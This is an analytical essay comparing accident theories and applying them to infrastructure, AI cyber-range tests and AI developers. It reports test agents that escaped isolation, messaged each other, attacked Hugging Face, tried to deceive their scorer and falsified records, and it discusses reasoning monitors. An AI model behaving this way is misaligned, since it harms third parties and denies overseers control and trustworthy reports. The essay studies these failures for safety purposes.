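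Dulac and colleagues apply this to Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven in 2000. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and the private companies that replaced it did not have to tell the responsible ministries when they found bacteria. Officials still had the authority to act but no longer received the information they needed. A diagram of who controlled the water supply, and what each of them could find out, would have revealed this gap without anyone having to predict the outbreak.

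They also use the approach to explain drift. In their simplified model of the *Columbia* accident, each successful launch raised expectations and created pressure for more launches. Safety work delayed launches, so NASA gave it less priority. Because no accident followed immediately, the change looked harmless, which encouraged further cuts. They suggest that an outside body could break this cycle by enforcing standards that managers could not relax to meet a schedule. The Berkeley researchers similarly observed that highly reliable organizations have outsiders watching them.

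Leveson and colleagues argue that accidents in an industry are not inherently normal or abnormal, because the risk depends on the particular design and on how uncertain people are about it. This follows from their objection to Perrow's chart, but it is a weaker answer to his warning about existing complex plants, whose owners may be unwilling to pay for a new design.

The evidence for STAMP is also limited. The analyses of Walkerton and *Columbia* show that it can organize an explanation after a disaster, when investigators already know which control failed. Stronger evidence would be that organizations using the method went on to have fewer accidents than similar organizations that did not use it. Controls also depend on the knowledge used to design and assess them. The metal strips in the Aloha aircraft were meant to keep a tear small, and an analyst who shared Boeing's beliefs would probably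 have judged them adequate.

Dulac and colleagues also sound much like Perrow when they write that once a system has drifted far enough, a small deviation can cause a catastrophe, and that if one event had not triggered the loss, another would have. Unlike him, they think managers and regulators can detect the drift and reverse it.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Roberts's test counts an organization as highly reliable if it has avoided tens of thousands of catastrophes. Dulac and colleagues object that a failure is conceivable in almost any second of a dangerous activity. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organization could have a fatal accident every day and still pass the test. They would instead compare accident rates over similar periods of the same activity, and they say landing on a carrier is relatively dangerous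 by that measure. Perrow's term "system accident" is no easier to apply, as the argument over Three Mile Island showed.

The two theories also apply at different levels, since the Berkeley group studied individual organizations and Perrow asked what society should do about whole technologies. An accident somewhere in an industry is much more likely than one at a particular plant, so it can be reasonable both for a manager to call the plant safe and for a government that licenses hundreds of plants to expect a disaster.

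A researcher who spends a few years with an organization may describe it accurately and still forecast its next 50 years poorly. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every decade, the probability of one is about 1 per cent in the first decade and about 15 per cent in the fifth. Haavik mentions the criticism that high-reliability researchers have neglected the role of public attention, and that normal accidents may return when that attention fades. Long studies of the same organizations would be the best way to check whether reliability lasts, but few researchers can stay for decades, and Perrow never said how long a normal accident might take to occur.

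People who agreed on all the numbers would still disagree because their values differ. Dulac and colleagues borrow the term "trans-scientific" from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for questions that also involve moral and political judgements, such as how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agreed that a fleet of reactors had a 55 per cent chance of one meltdown in 40 years. Someone worried mainly about air pollution and climate change might accept that, while someone who lived beside a reactor might not. People also disagree about who should have to prove their case when the probability is unknown. Perrow would give up a technology with a terrible worst case and affordable alternatives, even if it had a clean record. An operator with a clean record may think its critics should first show what is wrong.

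## From accidents to attacks: which theory fits the infrastructure an advanced AI might exploit

A clean safety record is some evidence about how often chance will cause a disaster, but it is a poor guide to how a plant would fare against someone who wanted to cause one. Perrow and the Berkeley researchers both studied failures that nobody intended. Their premises need checking again before anyone applies them to an attacker, whether a person using an AI or an AI acting on its own.

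### The same three faults, by chance and by choice

Suppose a chemical plant has a catastrophe only when three particular faults are present together. Each is present 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three are present at a random moment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Suppose an attacker can cause each fault with a probability of one half. The chance of causing all three is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If the operators recover nine times out of ten, the attacker succeeds about once in eighty attempts. The plant faces the one-in-a-million risk all the time but the one-in-eighty risk only when somebody attacks it, so the overall danger also depends on how many people want to attack and are able to.

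An attacker can improve these odds by waiting. A fault that is present 1 per cent of the time is present for three or four days a year. An attacker who notices it and strikes then has only two faults left to cause, and would succeed one time in four before allowing for any recovery. An attacker can also try repeatedly. At one chance in eighty, 80 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, provided the plant's staff learned nothing from the failed ones.

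*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies both theories to AI systems and describes an experiment that shows the same difference. While training a program by trial and error, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that disturbances chosen to cause trouble exposed failures that random ones would almost never have revealed. A machine that has coped with years of ordinary wear and bad weather may have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

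Experience with AI has also come mostly from accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 events then in a public database of AI incidents.

### Which numbers each side would dispute

Perrow would dispute the figure of one in a million. Faults that seem unrelated often share a cause, so they coincide more often than multiplying their probabilities suggests. There are also many possible combinations. If 1,000 sets of three faults were dangerous, and each had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be about one in a thousand. He would also doubt that operators recover nine times out of ten. The crew at Three Mile Island misread the plant for more than two hours when nobody was trying to deceive them, and an attacker might falsify the readings.

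The Berkeley researchers would object more to giving the attacker a one-in-two chance of causing each fault. On a carrier, a dozen people might hear a wrong setting and question it. If such vigilance cut that chance to one in ten, the attacker would cause all three faults once in a thousand attempts, and would also defeat the recovery once in ten thousand. The researchers would defend the recovery rate too, because they had watched crews catch mistakes every day. But those crews had practised handling slips and equipment faults, not sabotage.

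Neither side measured these quantities for attacks. The one-in-eight figure also holds only if the three attempts are independent. If one weakness gives access to all three controls, the attacker succeeds half the time, or one time in twenty once recovery is counted. Shared causes of failure therefore make attacks more likely to succeed, just as they make accidents more likely.

### What an attacker does to the two theories

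Perrow's two properties matter differently in an attack. A complex interaction surprises everyone, including an attacker. Nobody could have planned the explosion on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, because it depended on where the hull happened to tear. An attacker will usually prefer a sequence of events with a predictable outcome. Perrow considered dams relatively free of system accidents because engineers understand how they fail, but an attacker can understand this too.

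Tight coupling and the size of the hazard inside are therefore better guides than complexity to which systems attackers could damage badly. Complexity could become more useful to attackers if AI made it easier to search for harmful combinations of faults. Checking every set of three faults among 100 parts would take one engineer over a year, but a thousand copies of a program working at the same speed would need less than three hours. The plant's owners could run the same search with better drawings, but they would then have to fix what they found.

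The Berkeley conditions are also less reassuring under attack. Carrier crews became skilled by doing the same dangerous work thousands of times, while a company may never face a serious attack or may face a different one each time. Letting anyone stop the work prevents accidents, but an attacker who wants only disruption can try to provoke a stop. A hospital that shuts down its computers, for example, must still treat patients without them.

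### The power grid

Grid operators must match electricity supply to demand from moment to moment. *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018) calls the American grid tightly coupled by Perrow's definition because companies can rarely store power cheaply. Since then, California alone has installed more than ten gigawatts of batteries, which gives its operators some slack.

Perrow thought the power grid was mainly linear, but the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada looks more complex. Alarm software failed at an Ohio company, so its operators did not realize for more than an hour that they were losing transmission lines. The final collapse then took about seven minutes and left some 50 million people without power. Brown found that power engineers, with a few exceptions, had paid little attention to either theory.

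Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who had worked with the Berkeley group, spent years observing the control room that manages most of California's high-voltage grid. They started during the state's electricity crisis of 2001 and published their findings in *High Reliability Management* (2008). The controllers adapted their methods to the grid's instability and the number of options they had. With plenty of spare generation they could rely on routine. When options ran short, they used temporary fixes, and as a last resort they ordered local blackouts to save the rest of the system.

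The controllers kept a tightly coupled system working by improvising, which supports the Berkeley view. It also suggests that they could fail if they had too few options. Roe and Schulman worried about reforms that reduced controllers' options, and an attacker could do the same on purpose.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of equipment at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged systems that the companies needed to restore power remotely. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and everyone had electricity again within about six hours. The companies then had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

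The attack disabled the Ukrainian companies' computers, but they could still restore power because they had manual switches and people who knew how to use them. A more modern company that had cut its field crews might have taken much longer. But the Ukrainian companies distributed power locally, and the attackers didn't destroy large transformers or bring down the national grid, so the episode is weak evidence about recovery from a worse attack.

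### Financial markets

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss about twenty minutes later. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. In a joint report, American regulators traced this "Flash Crash" to a large automated sale of futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell later at a set price) in an already volatile market. Other trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Many traders then withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

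An automatic safeguard paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Exchanges later reversed some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades, whereas nuclear engineers can rarely pause an accident or undo its damage.

Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. In March 2020, market-wide pauses stopped trading four times in two weeks. The safeguards have also caused the kind of trouble Perrow expected. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders could not easily price a fund when they could not trade some of the shares it owned, so some funds fell much further than their holdings.

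In a market, it can be hard to tell an accident from an attack. American prosecutors alleged that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, contributed to the Flash Crash by placing orders he never meant to complete. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, but researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered. The trading pause worked without anyone having to know whether the crash was an accident or an attack.

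Closing a market is a good fallback because most investors can wait. The New York Stock Exchange shut for four trading days after the attacks of September 2001. Shutting down a payment system is a worse fallback, since people need to buy food while engineers investigate.

### Widely shared software

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many computers that had already crashed could not start properly to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

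If each repair took fifteen minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take over two million hours, about a year's work for a thousand people. Thousands of organizations did the work at the same time, and about 97 per cent of the machines were running again within a week.

Perrow's account fits this case well. The program was a safety device, and every copy failed for the same reason, so a second computer running the same software was no backup. CrowdStrike sent the update everywhere at once because customers wanted quick protection against new threats. It later began releasing such updates in stages, which gives engineers time to notice a fault before it spreads.

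Recovery also depended on how the customers were organized. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other affected US airlines recovered sooner. But all of them had help from a supplier that wanted to end the outage and told them how to repair their machines. An attacker would not have withdrawn the update or published instructions.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic control is the Berkeley group's strongest example, and its fallback has worked under extreme conditions. On 11 September 2001, American controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft within a few hours, although nobody had ever rehearsed clearing the country's entire airspace.

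Air traffic control computers and their backups can still fail for the same reason. On 28 August 2023, the British system that processes flight plans received one in which two places had the same abbreviation. The program could not handle it and shut down. The backup tried to process the same plan and shut down within seconds. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, after which staff had to enter plans by hand, which was far slower. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, but controllers kept aircraft safely apart by letting fewer of them fly.

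An attacker could probably cause delays like these. Causing a collision would be harder, because controllers, pilots and onboard collision warnings could each prevent it. But these defences can fail together even without an attacker, as they did in the 2025 collision near Washington.

### The four systems compared

The table rates each system on Perrow's two properties, on the conditions the Berkeley researchers associated with high reliability, and on whether people can keep the service running or restore it without the usual computers.

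| System | Interactive complexity | Coupling | High-reliability conditions | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Moderate | Tight | Strong in large control rooms, uneven in smaller companies | Good where companies keep manual switches and crews |
| Share trading | High | Very tight over minutes, loose over days | Partial: close regulation, but rival firms and no overall operator | Good: exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades |
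| Widely shared software | High | Tight when everyone gets an update at once | Weak: customers differ greatly and few can inspect the product | Slow: technicians repair machines individually |
| Air traffic control | Moderate | Loose while controllers keep aircraft apart | Strong | Good for safety, poor for punctuality |

These ratings are judgements with a weakness that Perrow admitted in his own chart, since an outage is easier to explain once its outcome is known. With that caution, Perrow's theory best fits shared software, and the Berkeley theory best fits air traffic control. The grid and share trading are tightly coupled, but skilled people or planned pauses have usually contained the damage.

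The table also leaves out how the systems depend on one another. Delta's passengers were stranded in 2024 even though air traffic control was working, and every system in the table needs electricity.

### The case for a fragile world

The fragile-world view rests on this kind of dependence. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that humanity might one day invent a technology that destroys civilization by default. Manheim argues that no single invention has to be so dangerous. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, people will come to depend on so many connected systems that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

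In Manheim's simplest model, an organization fails if any one of its suppliers fails. If it has 50 suppliers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, its own chance of failure is about 39 per cent. Manheim contrasts old family farms with modern ones. An old farm needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours, while a modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers.

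Manheim's best argument is that companies will spend less on resilience than society would want, because a company that fails can lose no more than it owns, even if its failure does far more damage to others. The money they do spend prevents small failures, and without these warnings people keep building larger and more closely connected systems. Companies may also not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

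For Manheim, collapse requires that people cannot return to simpler technology, that failures are rare enough for complexity to grow beyond what anyone can maintain or replace, and that the failures spread or share a cause. He also lists developments that would refute his argument, such as new technologies that favour robustness over efficiency in every critical area.

The easiest reply is that people can often find substitutes. If each of the 50 suppliers had an independent alternative that also failed 1 per cent of the time, the organization's chance of failure would drop from 39 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Manheim concedes that computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive failures, but he answers that the engineers prepared for the failures they expected. His answer is stronger for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can look for a shared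 supplier or an unexpected fault.

A harder objection is that a collapse could be almost certain over an indefinite future and still be a negligible risk this century. Perrow's "sooner or later" has the same problem. The outages of recent decades ended in hours or days. Manheim could reply that a slow build-up would look like this, but then a long period without collapse would support his view as much as his critics'.

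AI might make failures happen sooner by connecting systems more closely. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow's theory implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default if AI turns the whole world into a tightly coupled complex system. That condition matters, as Perrow himself found when the Year 2000 bug caused only isolated failures.

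AI could also weaken manual fallback. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, an engineer's essay from 2026, considers a proposal to let AI agents respond first when a computer service fails. The writer expects this to work in many cases, but worries about an unusual failure in which the agents make matters worse before calling anyone, so that people have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did. People sometimes make failures worse too. In 2012 engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital tried to stop a faulty program by removing new code, which made the problem worse, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

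### The case for a robust world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity or the internet. The term is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents.

They expect defences at the places attackers target to be society's main protection against AI misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training an AI model to refuse harmful requests will never be enough. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and defenders have been improving them against human attackers for decades.

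Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that AI also helps defenders. An organization can use it to find weaknesses in its own systems and fix them before an attack. They therefore oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies. Such restrictions would leave many users depending on the same few models, which could create single points of failure. Their example is the worms, or self-copying malicious programs, that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

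Some evidence supports this. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, used several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform and reported that every model found something worth fixing. In a trial described in the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, teams searching government software for flaws got the best results when they gave models narrow tasks and kept a human expert involved in important decisions.

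Defenders must also repair the weaknesses they find, though, and they may be slow to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their essay that industries where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology slowly, sometimes decades after its invention, because regulators and managers insist on caution. This should limit accidents with AI, but it could also delay defensive AI in water companies and hospitals, while criminals need nobody's approval to use AI. A company may also wait months for a chance to repair a control system that it cannot easily switch off.

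In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson proposes a way to avoid depending on that race. He manages research on protecting critical functions at Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government. He argues that companies connected their infrastructure for efficiency and have strong short-term reasons to keep it connected. He wants engineers to identify the functions that must not fail and make it impossible for any digital attack to cause the worst outcomes. A simple example would be a mechanical valve that releases pressure whatever the computer commands.

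Steffenson has an interest in recommending methods his laboratory developed, but the idea is consistent with Perrow's advice to loosen coupling and Leveson's advice to remove hazards. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour hardening critical infrastructure. They differ from the fragile-world view mainly on whether society will do enough hardening before attackers become much more capable, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

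Even a very successful attack might not lead to collapse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the initial harm, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover as separate steps. They point out that evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid is evidence that attackers can cut off power, and also that people can restore it.

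### Simulated attacks in 2026

AISI has measured one of these steps using "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI model tries to take control without human help. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It did not complete a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

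AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. These samples are small, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Another new model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded every time it finished, while the older GPT-5.6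 Sol always failed. With 95 per cent confidence, those 12 successes put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on that network above about 78 per cent.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. The testers had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards against harmful use were off.

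Zero Energy also had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment, and these omissions could work in either direction. Removing users and old equipment probably made it harder to attack than many real networks, as Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

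AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because better tools, more money or human guidance could make the models more capable than the test showed, while alert defenders could still stop them more often than the simulation did.

The safeguards may not keep these abilities from criminals for long. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, organizations will have only months to prepare for attackers with similar models.

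Each attempt on the ranges ended when the model reached its goal or ran out of time or money, so AISI did not measure how quickly people could detect the intrusion, isolate the damage and restore the service. The ranges also did not show whether trouble in one company would spread to others. Real incidents provide only scattered evidence. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, which is serious for people who rely on benefits but well short of a national collapse.

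Operators' ability to recover could matter more than attackers' growing skill. Suppose AI raised the attacker's chance of causing each of the three faults in the chemical plant from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance of causing all three would rise from 12.5 to 73 per cent. If operators still recovered nine times out of ten, about 7 per cent of attacks would succeed, but if they recovered 99 times out of 100, fewer than 1 per cent would. Haigh's advice to organizations included keeping tested backups, practising their response, and being able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

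## AI developers as hazardous organizations

Before an advanced AI can reach a power grid or a bank, staff at the company that built it train it, test it and decide when to release it. If they lose control of it, the next barrier is other organizations' defences. The questions that Perrow and the Berkeley researchers asked therefore apply to AI developers too.

### Applying the theories to AI

Scholars first applied the theories to AI systems in use. In *Regulating for Normal AI Accidents* (2018), Matthijs Maas argued that even AI with a narrow purpose is often part of opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, which makes normal accidents likely. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy predicted that coupling would tighten as algorithms interacted directly with one another, and that a normal accident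 would eventually happen.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich started instead from the Berkeley research, which he found through Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, as he recalls in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). In 2018 he argued that every AI system is deployed by a human organization, so in dangerous uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organization. Williams and Yampolskiy later combined both theories with open systems theory, which studies how organizations depend on their surroundings.

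In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's ideas to AI, including her lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". He criticized AI safety research for concentrating on the technical parts of the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues similarly object that benchmark scores measure a model and not the organization around it. They also reject the idea that disasters are freak events. In the cases they studied, people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act, which is closer to Hopkins's view than to Perrow's.

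*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's account of NASA to the leading AI companies and describes four mechanisms. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to slow down have to prove their case. Each release without a disaster seems to justify the next. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching people with the authority to act on them. And companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the official safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

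The comparison is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters. They acknowledge that such cases show how these mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. Their evidence about AI companies comes largely from published policies and the public resignations of safety researchers, because outsiders seldom see a company's internal decisions. An incident in July 2026 made some of OpenAI's internal decisions public.

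### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out many steps on their own, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

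Some agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet anyway. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated with staff from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, but between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on its servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied some internal data.

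Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon found a way to produce the codes without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer also checked how each agent had obtained its code, so they tried to deceive it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their codes, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

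### System accident or management failure?

Parts of this story fit Perrow's theory well. Tasks that should have been separate affected one another through software that all the agents used for an ordinary purpose. The agents both communicated and got out through this software, so a shared cause defeated two barriers at once. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

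A test of this size should produce some rare behaviour, though. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a test with 30,000 agents would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one board, and a single board was enough for hundreds of other agents to join. The behaviour was also not new in July. The two accounts OpenAI published show how much its staff had already seen.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
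|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using shared software as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the shared software, which had crashed the day before | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |
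| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Staff restarted the hacking tests |

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. Staff had repaired the shared software as though a component had failed, but the agents' behaviour had not changed.

Before the attack, the test was also not tightly coupled in the way a reactor is. OpenAI's staff could have stopped it on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and lost little except time and data. Coupling had tightened by 11 July, when hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours, before any committee could have met.

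Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe. In July, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI improved those monitors knowing about the incident.

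By Perrow's standard, this was mainly a management failure. The message boards in May were a surprise, and it is understandable that the staff didn't expect them. But by late June the people on call had connected the message board to the test, and that knowledge did not reach the leaders who needed it. The Davis-Besse memo had stalled in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

Perrow could answer, as he did about Three Mile Island, that the warning stands out only in hindsight. To judge the advice of 27 June fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts the staff received that month and how many were harmless. He could also point to 8 July, when the agents found another route after one was closed. A better-run company might have stopped this attack but missed a different one.

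The incident also bears on a dispute between researchers who study AI models and those who study organizations. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that draw attention away from the surrounding system. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and supporting software of its public product, so the surroundings mattered a great deal. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the models for similar cheating. And even after a hundredfold reduction, a test with 30,000 agents would produce about three break-in attempts if one agent in 100 would otherwise try.

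### Detection, disclosure and outside investigation

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the intrusion, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network started an investigation, and on 20 July staff connected the two events, nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. The Berkeley researchers saw much greater alertness on carriers, where a listener might catch a wrong setting in seconds.

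OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. It published a long report five weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on that report for its account of the missed signals, so the most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's own account. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but uses "could have" in the technical report.

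The outside investigation was unusual for the industry, but narrow. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so many that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information.

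*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The outside investigators could therefore say a great deal about the agents but very little about the organization, which both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers would want to examine. Only OpenAI has described the decision not to stop the test in June.

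METR's staff also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same model, because the board is independent of both the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full.

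OpenAI's reforms come closer to the carriers' practice. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, somebody had to make a case for stopping. The company is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. If most alerts turn out to be false, tired staff may learn to dismiss them, so the pause rule's value will depend on how often people use it.

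### Knowledge and stability

The organizations studied at Berkeley knew their equipment thoroughly, and it changed slowly. AI developers understand their models less well, and the models change quickly. OpenAI did not discover that unauthorized communication among its agents had been rising during training until it searched their records after the attack. Engineers can list the ways an arresting cable may fail, but a general-purpose model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can list everything it might do.

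Safety research on these models also gets little independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for a field whose claims may be used to decide whether a dangerous system is safe to run.

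Developers do have a source of information that reactor operators lacked. Models often write out their reasoning as they work, and staff or other programs can read this record. In July, agents plainly stated in that record that they were going beyond their task. But Navaie notes that AI adds an adversarial element that high-reliability engineering largely does not face, since a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The falsifications were easy to spot, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not have to deal with gauges that tried to mislead them.

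Fast change makes this ignorance harder to overcome. The leading developers are, as Barkett and colleagues point out, not much more than a decade old, while NASA already had mature procedures when its practices drifted, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. An AI company may replace a model within months, so experience with the old one is weak evidence about the new one. Barkett and colleagues therefore want a separate safety case for each generation of models, whatever the record of its predecessors.

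### Safety against speed

In high-reliability organizations, people agree that safety comes first, even when it reduces output. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for light regulation because the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Perrow made similar trade-offs when he argued for keeping aircraft and giving up nuclear power, so Altman's view is not unreasonable in itself. But the Berkeley researchers would not have called an organization highly reliable if its leaders accepted serious failures in return for progress.

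Anthropic's record shows how competition can affect the priority a developer gives to safety. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because a careful company that pauses alone may just let a less careful one take the lead. But a pledge that depends on competitors' progress is weakest when the race is close, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. U.S. airlines dealt with this problem by agreeing not to compete on safety.

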